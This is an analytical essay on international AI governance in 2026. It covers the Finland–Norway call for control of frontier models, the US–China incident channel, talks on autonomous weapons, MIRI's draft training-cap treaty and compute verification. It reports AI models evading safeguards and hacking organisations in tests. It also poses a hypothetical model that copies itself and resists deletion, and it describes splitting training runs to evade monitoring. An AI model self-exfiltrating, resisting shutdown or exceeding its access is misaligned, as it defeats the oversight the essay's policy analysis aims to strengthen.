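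It is harder to tell whether the convention has changed what states expect of one another. One sign would be governments citing it when they criticise each other or ask for something new. The Finland–Norway call of September 2026 was a good opportunity to cite it. Norway, Iceland, Moldova and the EU were all among the convention's first signatories, and their leaders endorsed the call. The call is for AI that respects international law and for a new international institution, but it does not mention the convention or the conference the convention would create.

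### The call for control of frontier models

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of frontier AI models on 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. The text contains a request to each of three groups (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

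1. **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
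3. **UN member states** should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The 22 signatories came from 20 countries (Finland's president and prime minister both signed) and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. None came from the United States, China, Britain or France.

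The first request comes closest to stating a norm. It names an actor and an action clearly enough for others to spot a violator, and it describes something the leading Western developers mostly do already. The third concerns a new institution and is much vaguer. Leaders can "explore" one for years without breaking any promise, and Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out that they did not specify the thresholds or set up a mandatory testing regime.

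The organisers deliberately left the terms open. Stubb told Politico that he would personally like a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, within the UN, but did not insist on it because some governments have reservations about the UN. He hoped that the United States and China would eventually join. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) relays these remarks and adds that the organisers chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown, and that Støre wanted the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to take the matter further. Leaving the terms open probably won the organisers more signatures, but it also means that a signature is little evidence of whether a government would accept real limits.

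Some signatories may have cared most about access. The call warns against widening the gap between countries in how much they benefit from AI, and asks for expertise in all regions, which matters more in Nairobi than in Berlin. As in the climate talks, governments can work on the same text for different reasons, at least until it requires them to give something up.

Critics thought even this was the wrong place to spend effort. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather see the EU and the American government enforce existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion, with prison for executives or fines in the billions (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter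 KI*). He is right about how long an agreement would take, and enforcement would also give a later treaty more practice to build on. But it would do nothing about a laboratory in a country that did not want to prosecute, and that is the main reason for wanting a treaty.

### Washington, Beijing and the UN

A treaty on frontier AI would matter little without the United States and China, and their stated positions on international governance differ. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. VOA reported that he also called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed watching. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, was asked in September whether talks between the two powers would be enough to govern AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through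 inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes him, by contrast, as supporting the UN's role as "the main channel", while also wanting to keep talking to Washington.

Finland and Norway had asked UN members to consider a new institution, which fits China's position quite well, but China did not sign. It may prefer a text it helped write, or it may risk little by supporting the UN while American opposition makes a strong UN body unlikely. Public statements can't show which explanation is right, but a Chinese proposal that specified inspections of China's own laboratories would.

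The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, along with a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states discuss policy. On the day of the Finland–Norway call, the panel warned that present safeguards were "unravelling", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the panel's first thematic brief and urged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to contribute (El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*).

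The AI panel resembles the expert panels of the ozone regime, which reported to a conference that could turn their findings into binding limits, but the governments it reports to have not agreed on any limits to adjust. The panel could still help create shared definitions, which are among the easier norms to build, if engineers from both leading powers take part and start using its terms.

### The US–China incident channel

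On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led their governments' first dialogue on AI under a new arrangement. It took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The governments did agree to continue the dialogue and to create a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

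The Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", while the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred vocabulary, but the American title might lead readers to expect talks about future systems more capable than any human, and the Chinese title talks about everything from chatbots to drones.

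EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found in mid-November that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would call for an alert or what either side should do after one. Bessent also expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither.

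The missing threshold is a problem because experts who favour the channel have different events in mind. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm. The table applies each idea to three events.

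| Event | Alert if the trigger is unauthorised access? | Alert if the trigger is serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters non-public parts of the other country's health statistics website, and nobody finds that it opened patient records | Yes | No |
| An accidental AI cyberattack shuts down a hospital in the other country | Yes | Yes |
| A model under test copies itself to another of its developer's own servers and resists deletion | No | No |

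The first event resembles one that OpenAI disclosed, in which a model got into part of an Australian government service during an internal exercise in June. Neither trigger covers the third event, which would probably worry many safety researchers more than the first.

Even with a threshold, a government can share only the incidents it knows about. Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major companies to report serious incidents. Only some US states have such rules. A Californian company whose agent broke into a Chinese server might not have to report it immediately, or at all, so the US government might first learn of the incident from a complaint by the Chinese government.

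Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria for alerts or an understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Melanie Sisson of Brookings would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and would quickly send anything that touched nuclear command systems to the two leaders. The distinction is sensible, but the government receiving the alert has to believe the sender's account, and an attacker would also describe its attack as an accident.

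The next round of the US-China AI dialogue was meant to work out some of the details. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had set it for 27 November and were discussing the agenda and who would attend. Neither government appears to have published any results.

#### Habits before rules

Many analysts think the channel could be useful without written rules, at least for now. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. If the same officials exchange a few minor alerts each year, they learn whom to call, what the other side's engineers mean by their terms and how much detail to expect. Chan suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September results may already be near the limit of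 what the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still values the talks as a way to build confidence.

This is Brunnée and Toope's argument on a small scale. Shared practice would give terms such as "loss of control" a meaning that drafters could not supply now.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea, after years of dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. It gave captains rules and signals to use and required the two navies to meet every year. The navies' habit of talking came partly from this written agreement, so analysts who want habits first and rules later may be oversimplifying the order. A short AI agreement that set only a yearly meeting, contact points and a first list of reportable events might start the habit sooner.

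Regular contact between these two governments has also broken down easily. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The AI dialogue runs alongside negotiations on tariffs, so a trade dispute could interrupt it too. Triolo expects a channel to be useful when tensions are high, but only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send through it.

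### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running negotiation on AI concerns autonomous weapons. In 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty of 1980, decided to take up the subject. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which keeps humans responsible for decisions to use weapons. By the autumn of 2026, they had not adopted any binding rule on the subject.

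On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to prepare a text. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), the governments did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

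Parties to the 1980 convention work by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can hold up the rest. The modest landmine limits they agreed on led Canada to start its own negotiations in 1996. Supporters of a ban on some autonomous weapons could do the same and negotiate a treaty among willing states. But the states with the most advanced drones would probably not join, and the withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that parties with a dangerous neighbour might leave.

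The talks on autonomous weapons complicate the advice to negotiate about narrow problems. The Council of Europe's drafters finished their much broader convention in about two years, while the weapons negotiators have taken thirteen years to agree to begin drafting. The convention was quick to write partly because it exempted defence and required little of states that were already regulating AI, such as the EU's members. A limit on autonomous weapons would make armies give up something they want. How much a treaty requires of states seems to explain the difference better than how many issues it covers, though two cases can't prove it.

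If Bode is right that armies lower the standard of human control by using such weapons, the delay may also have left the experts with a weaker common practice to write down than their predecessors had in 2014.

Trump and Xi reached their own understanding on human involvement in military decisions two days before the Geneva decision. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that nobody has explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. The Chinese account was more cautious than Bessent's. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on weapons.

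In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. That pledge was narrower than the promise about major military operations, but much easier to understand. It resembles Schelling's "no gas", while the broader promise has many of the problems of "some gas". Two American presidents from different parties reached a similar understanding with the same Chinese leader, which is encouraging because a norm needs to outlast the people who announce it. But neither pledge included a way to check compliance, and armies keep their command procedures secret.

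### Whether it takes a crisis

Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in March 2026 that only a crisis would make international governance of AI possible. Events soon partly tested that claim. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the company, put the chance above 10 per cent. Within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run three of the leading developers, called for AI development to slow down.

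The leaders who endorsed the Finland–Norway call referred to AI systems that had evaded safeguards and got into real computers. Britain did not sign the call at its launch, but on 12 November it issued a joint statement with Norway that covered AI security and international governance (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The timing suggests that these incidents gave leaders a reason to act together, and to that extent Chatham House was right.

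However, not all of the autumn's diplomacy came from the summer's alarm. EconoTimes describes the US–China channel as building on an earlier plan for incident alerts, and the Geneva talks had their own timetable. Governments also wrote the Council of Europe convention, and Biden and Xi made their nuclear pledge, without any comparable AI disaster. So some kinds of agreement do not require a crisis. Demanding agreements may require one, but none followed the summer's alarm.

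A defender of the crisis argument could reply that the summer's incidents were too small. They embarrassed several companies, but hardly anyone outside the industry felt the effects. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council similarly told VOA that fatal mistakes in military AI would continue "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider", though he would prefer governments to act before then. The defender's reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test, because any crisis that doesn't lead to a treaty can be called too small. A fairer version would specify in advance what kind of event should be enough, such as an AI accident that kills people in two countries.

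Earlier regimes suggest that preparation matters as much as the shock. The Geneva Protocol came ten years after the chlorine attack at Ypres. Governments agreed on CFC limits about 28 months after the news of the ozone hole, with a framework treaty already written. FATF already existed and acted within weeks of the September 2001 attacks. If a serious AI accident happened in 2027, diplomats would have the UN's scientific panel, a hotline without a published threshold and perhaps a half-drafted text on weapons. They would be only slightly better prepared than in 2024.

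A crisis can also drive governments apart. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Straits Times reported that Bessent defended the American lead in AI as protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. After a worse incident, a government that already thinks this way might spend its money on catching up or pulling ahead. In the hold-or-race game, the same accident could persuade one state that racing alone is too dangerous to be worth much, while persuading its rival that the first state is already racing.

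## Testing proposed treaties on frontier AI training and deployment

No text that governments have agreed so far caps AI training. The most detailed draft treaty that would do so comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its researchers think that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the draft's fifteen articles in treaty language, with notes on the reasons and precedents for them. They do not expect governments to adopt the text soon, but it is specific enough to show which shared rules a training cap would need.

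### What the draft would require

The central rule would cap any new training run at 10²⁴ operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and less than the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations. A run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission. In Downs and colleagues' terms, this would be a very deep treaty, because the leading developers train far above the cap.

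Anyone who owned AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared and monitored facility. The number comes from working out how long a hidden cluster would need. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, and a well-run cluster achieves roughly half of that, so 16 chips manage

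16 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second.

At that rate, a cheat with an undeclared cluster could carry out a small run of 10²² operations unnoticed in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴.

Better training methods would gradually weaken any such limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling four years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 8.1 × 10²⁵ operations today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and making or designing better AI chips.

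A council of the United States and China would run the agreement by consensus, and other powers might join the council later. A technical body under the council would keep the register of chips, check how their owners used them and propose new limits.

### The norms behind each clause

The table compares the main clauses with the four kinds of norm that an AI treaty depends on: that states keep agreements, share definitions, consider the same conduct unacceptable, and judge and respond to breaches in a common way.

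| Clause | Norm it needs most | Does that norm exist? | Could the clause produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | Shared definitions, and a shared view that a larger run is wrong | Partly. The EU, California and South Korea count operations, but China's rules do not, and no government treats a large run as wrong in itself | The definitions, yes. The sense of wrongdoing, only if both governments already fear large runs |
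| Threshold of 16 H100-equivalents | Shared definitions | No. Existing laws ignore clusters this small | Yes, because one number serves about as well as another nearby. Finding the clusters is a separate problem |
| Chip tracking | Honest declarations, as part of keeping agreements | Partly. Exporters screen buyers under American controls, but mainly to keep chips from China | Probably, since each shipment that matches the records gives the other side some reason for trust |
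| Research restrictions | A shared view of unacceptable conduct | Hardly. Laboratories compete to make these discoveries | Doubtful, because officials would have to draw the line case by case |
| US–China council | A shared way of judging breaches | No | Only with goodwill, because each member can block a decision against itself |
| Technical body | Shared definitions and test methods | A little, among Western evaluators | Yes, over several years, if engineers from both countries work in it |
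| Challenge inspections | A shared way of judging breaches | For chemical and nuclear sites, but not for data centres | Possibly, if inspections became routine, but either power could stop them at the start |

The draft's definitions are its strongest part. Engineers might disagree about how to count operations at different levels of precision, so the draft uses whichever is higher, the total in the format the chip used or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format. It defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, which covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But using an old model to write training data for a new one adjusts no parameters, so that computation seems not to count toward the limit, though the EU's method would include it.

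The articles also leave unclear whether the operations used in successive training runs on one model are counted together. A company could spend 9 × 10²³ operations on a model and then train it ten more times with 9 × 10²² each, for a total of 1.8 × 10²⁴. The two inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, so whether the company could do this would depend more on them than on the text.

Danger is harder to define. The draft describes superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. It therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the parties only have to agree that a training run was too large. This is clever, but it depends on both governments thinking the limit is about right. If Chinese officials came to see 10²⁴ as far too low, they would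 regard exceeding it as a harmless breach.

The research restrictions have the least precedent. A hospital's engineers might, for example, find a way to train image models with a tenth of the usual computation. The draft treaty encourages research on medical diagnosis but restricts methods that would greatly reduce the computation needed for general-purpose AI, and this method might fall into both categories. Someone would have to decide whether the engineers could publish it.

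Scher and colleagues point to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists accepted limits on experiments with recombinant DNA. Those scientists did set a norm for their own field, but leading biologists had called for the limits themselves. The draft treaty would impose limits on researchers whose employers pay them to do the work it restricts. Perhaps 5,000 of these researchers work at the top AI companies, few enough for governments to keep track of most of them. The drafters also expect that if the work were illegal, researchers would stop considering it respectable. That could happen, since most people prefer a lawful job, but it would take longer than passing the law.

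### Who decides that a party has cheated

Suppose American satellites detect heat from an undeclared building in western China. The United States can ask for a challenge inspection, and China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so China would have to agree to an inspection of its own building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

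Under another version of the treaty, neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting superintelligence, would let a majority of a 15-member council approve inspections. The council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. The United States and China would probably be harder to persuade to sign this version. In the two-power version, each government would rely heavily on its own spies and satellites, and the technical body would have to give both governments everything it learned.

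The lack of a neutral judge matters most in the article on "protective actions". A party with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence could sabotage the project or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other parties would agree not to treat this as aggression. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it would again decide by consensus, so the attacker could block a finding against itself.

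The target might also be a state that never joined, and a treaty cannot take away a non-party's rights without its consent. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which they read as allowing a state to strike first. A country whose data centre had just been destroyed would be unlikely to accept that reading. The article might still deter a secret project, but through fear of the two powers rather than a shared way of judging breaches.

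### Access to chips as a reason to join

Under the draft, parties could keep and buy AI chips, while non-parties would normally get none. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a less restrictive scheme that also uses access to chips as an incentive. An International AI Agency would write safety standards for frontier models, monitor companies and data centres, and help more countries benefit from AI. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly ties nuclear exports to the IAEA's safeguards.

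The supply of chips makes this plausible. Belfield notes that each of the goods on a nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas only one to three companies handle many of the steps in making advanced AI chips. The agreement would also not affect most of the chip trade, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is of the relevant kind. Any chips a country had stockpiled would fall behind newer ones within a few years or even months.

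This scheme needs less agreement than the MIRI draft because it sets no permanent ceiling. Governments would only have to accept that companies should train large models under supervision. A government might join just to get chips and come to believe in the standards later, or never. FATF's experience suggests that such pressure can get laws passed fairly quickly but is much less reliable at getting officials to apply them.

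Belfield thinks that an agency of American allies, without China, is the more likely outcome. The chip agreement needs co-operation from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which already work together on export controls. Such a group could develop common standards sooner than Washington and Beijing. But it would give China a stronger reason to make its own chips, and it would leave out the country whose restraint American officials most want to secure. The MIRI draft carries the opposite risk because it gives China a veto over everything.

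Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that governments do not agree on how dangerous frontier AI is. Belfield replies that tests on each new generation of models will produce the evidence. Tests can show that a model helps a beginner make a virus, but governments would still have to decide how much help is too much. In May 2024, a group of governments planned to work on such thresholds before a summit the following February. The leaders who called in September 2026 for control of frontier models still did not specify any thresholds.

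National rules have also been a less stable basis than the proposal assumed. In September 2024, American developers had to report their largest training runs to the government under an executive order, which President Trump revoked four months later.

### Parties with different reasons for a limit

An agreement could attract more members by letting each keep its own reasons for joining. Finke explains that this would make it harder to decide when to end the agreement, because the parties can tell that a danger has passed only if they agree on what it was. The treaties in the study set no criteria for ending them, and neither does the MIRI draft. It would last indefinitely, with only suggested conditions for lifting it, such as a consensus among experts that methods for controlling superintelligence work.

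In the earlier example of two imaginary states, Arden signed a training cap because its officials feared losing control of AI, while Belmore signed because its officials feared mass unemployment. Five years later, researchers find a reliable way to keep powerful models under control. Arden's officials think the cap has done its job, but Belmore's officials, who were never much worried about control, think Arden is about to break a promise.

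They would probably disagree sooner. In the second year, Arden might ask for an exemption for a large model that only does accounting. Its officials would consider the model harmless, but to Belmore's officials it would be exactly what they had signed the treaty to prevent. A lawyer could not settle the dispute by interpreting the cap according to its purpose, because the two governments had different purposes.

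This also weakens the main reason to comply in Finke's scenario, which is to protect one's reputation. A breach would hurt Arden's reputation much less if half the world thought its accounting model was within the spirit of the treaty.

Drafters could write a single purpose into the text. The MIRI draft does this in its preamble, where the parties declare their alarm that superintelligence would kill everyone. But Scher and colleagues also hope to win over governments that worry instead about unemployment or military instability. Those governments would have to declare a fear they did not share, and other parties could hardly rely on them to interpret the treaty in light of it.

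Finke looked for tests that the parties could agree on in advance, but each has problems. For instance, the parties might lift the cap once outsiders could no longer trick a model into giving harmful answers. In one trial, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model without getting it to answer all ten forbidden questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

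The default when the parties disagree may therefore matter more than the test. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, which the parties could extend by two years or end. Because an extension needs agreement, the party that fears AI least could end the limits by refusing. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue until both powers agree to relax them, which favours the more fearful party.

The proposed notice periods for withdrawal reflect different worries. Finke suggests four months, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed for a frontier data centre, so that parties could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Scher and colleagues worry more about the departing state than about outsiders, so they want twelve months and would make that state give up or disable its large clusters.

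### What verification can replace

In the hold-or-race game, good inspectors reduced how much two states had to trust each other. A government that can count its rival's chips does not have to rely on its rival's figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of doing this by how close they are to use. The table gives examples from each level.

| Readiness | Examples | Possible use in a treaty |
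|---|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection, electricity monitoring, cloud companies' billing records | Finding large data centres and checking declared ones |
| Needs engineering work | Chip registers; locating a chip by how quickly it answers a signal | Noticing when someone moves or smuggles chips |
| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters inside chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, remote off-switches | Confirming the size of a run without trusting the owner |
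| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only if several governments approve | Preventing one government from acting alone |

Most of the tools that would best support a treaty are in the third row. Ansari reports estimates that counters and similar devices would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take about four more years to become common. If work had started in April 2026, these chips would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects the few countries that control advanced chip-making to lose much of their leverage between about 2032 and 2036, so there is little room for delay.

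Until then, inspectors would rely on older methods with known gaps. Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic, and in one test it was right 95 per cent of the time. But nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to hide the training. A developer could also split the training into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train BLOOM, an open language model, could be disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10²² each. The MIRI draft requires no approval for jobs up to that size. An inspectorate with records from every data centre might connect the jobs, but a single cloud company would see only the ones it ran.

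Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their draft treaty's threshold of 16 is well below what foreign governments could check by themselves. Those governments would depend on each state's police to search honestly, and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

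Ansari argues that the devices can be breakable as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors could find later, as it does with the IAEA's seals on nuclear equipment. This standard is sensible, but traces only help if the parties agree on what they show and are prepared to act on them.

No instrument can measure whether a model is dangerous. Suppose inspectors approve a training run of 8 × 10²³ operations, which is below the treaty's ceiling and uses only permitted methods, and the resulting model is very good at finding flaws in software. The American inspector thinks it will help companies repair their systems, while her Chinese colleague thinks it is a weapon. The inspectors agree on every recorded detail of the run but still have no common rule for what to do next.

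Verification also works better for training than for use. Scher and colleagues focus on training partly because, in August 2025, existing models did not clearly seem able to speed up AI research much. That assumption is weaker at the end of 2026, when AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research. An inspector who found a million copies of a permitted model running would have to find out whether they were designing medicines or better training methods.

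### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

If AI agents do more of a government's work, they might enforce the rules themselves. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal from the Institute for Law and AI, describes agents that would refuse any instruction that breached a chosen treaty, whether the treaty covered AI or another subject, such as the laws of war or export controls. The proposal covers agents that states use but not those of private companies, although companies for now carry out most frontier training.

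Such an agent could be more dependable than an official. It would not give in to a minister who wanted to cheat once, and it could apply the treaty to thousands of decisions a day. If other states could confirm that the agents worked as promised, they would not need to trust the government's intentions nearly as much.

The agent would still have to decide what the treaty means. Suppose the treaty forbids research that would "materially advance" superintelligence, and officials in Arden and Belmore each ask an agent to make a medical model cheaper to train. Arden's agent refuses because the method would also work for general-purpose models. Belmore's agent helps because the request is about medicine. Both agents have followed the treaty as they interpret it, but Arden now suspects Belmore of cheating.

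*Treaty-Following AI* considers two ways to settle what a treaty means. Agents could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of interpretation, or states could write special ones and set up a tribunal to decide disputes. Under the first, an agent faces the same difficulty as a human lawyer when the parties have no common usage. The second could work, but the states would have to agree on the judges. They might instead use identical agents in both countries, so that the same question always got the same answer, but whoever trained those agents would have great influence over what the treaty meant.

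Before signing a treaty, negotiators could have each side's agents apply the draft to a few thousand invented cases and compare the answers. The draft would probably be clear enough in the cases where the agents agreed. Disagreements would show the negotiators what they still had to discuss. This would take fairly little effort, though it would not itself create a shared understanding.

The proposal would treat an agent's actions as those of the state that uses it. If agents' decisions also counted as evidence of how the parties interpret the treaty, a government might try to shift the treaty's meaning by retraining its agents, and the other parties might not notice until the agents had made thousands of decisions based on the new interpretation.

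### Settling the details later

Advocates of a treaty can reasonably answer many of these objections by saying that no treaty begins with its details settled. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses and leave many definitions to later annexes. They compare this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did not settle the details of inspections at the start.

The comparison holds for chips. Officials could agree now on a duty to register large clusters and settle the forms and serial numbers over the following year, because everyone would know roughly what the duty meant. The comparison is less convincing for research, where the meaning of a rule depends mostly on its details. A scientist told not to "materially advance" superintelligence still does not know whether she may publish her paper.

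The nuclear treaty also had a body, the IAEA, that could finish the work. Its inspectors had years of experience, and its board could decide by vote. The draft's technical body would start with no experience, and either of the two powers it answered to could block it. Its head could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both powers approved it. If they could not agree, the old limit would stay in force and become less effective every month as methods improved.

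Even a limit stated as a clear number can require shared practice in measuring it. The drafters cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. American officials repeatedly accused Moscow of exceeding the cap, partly because they judged Soviet explosions by how strongly similar ones shook the ground in Nevada, where the rock is different. The two countries took 16 years to agree on how to measure the explosions, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, two years after scientists from each country had measured an explosion at the other's test site.

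### Whether shared fear can stand in for shared practice

The advocates' second answer is that fear can make states accept rules that they are not yet in the habit of accepting. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft argues that states often seem to lack the will for a policy until suddenly they have it. An alarming near miss, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger might change their minds quickly. Finke similarly thinks that fear of nuclear war led governments to accept nuclear inspections they would otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive.

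If each government believed that racing ahead would probably destroy it as well as its rival, neither would gain by cheating, and fairly rough rules could be enough at first.

Fear of nuclear war after the Cuban missile crisis quickly produced a treaty, but only for conduct that governments could already observe. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would have led to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Within ten months, the American, Soviet and British governments had banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were much harder to detect, and continued them for decades.

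An AI scare might have a similar result. Governments could probably agree within months to declare their largest data centres and warn each other of very large training runs, since they could check much of this from outside. Agreeing on research limits or a threshold of 16 chips would be harder. Both sides would also have to fear the same thing, but one government might fear losing control of AI while the other feared losing to its rival.

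MIRI partly accepts the need for practice in its own timetable. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure and begin to track chips at home. They would then open secure channels, exchange information about their most powerful systems and announce major training runs in advance. After testing verification methods together, they would agree on the ceiling.

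*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises against small steps that leave AI research running, arguing that the situation is already out of hand. If that is right, Washington and Beijing might have to accept a ceiling before they had the practice to run it well, but a badly run ceiling could still be better than none. They have not taken even the small steps in order. By December 2026, they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which belongs to the second stage, but had announced no joint pledge on infrastructure or exchange of information about data centres.
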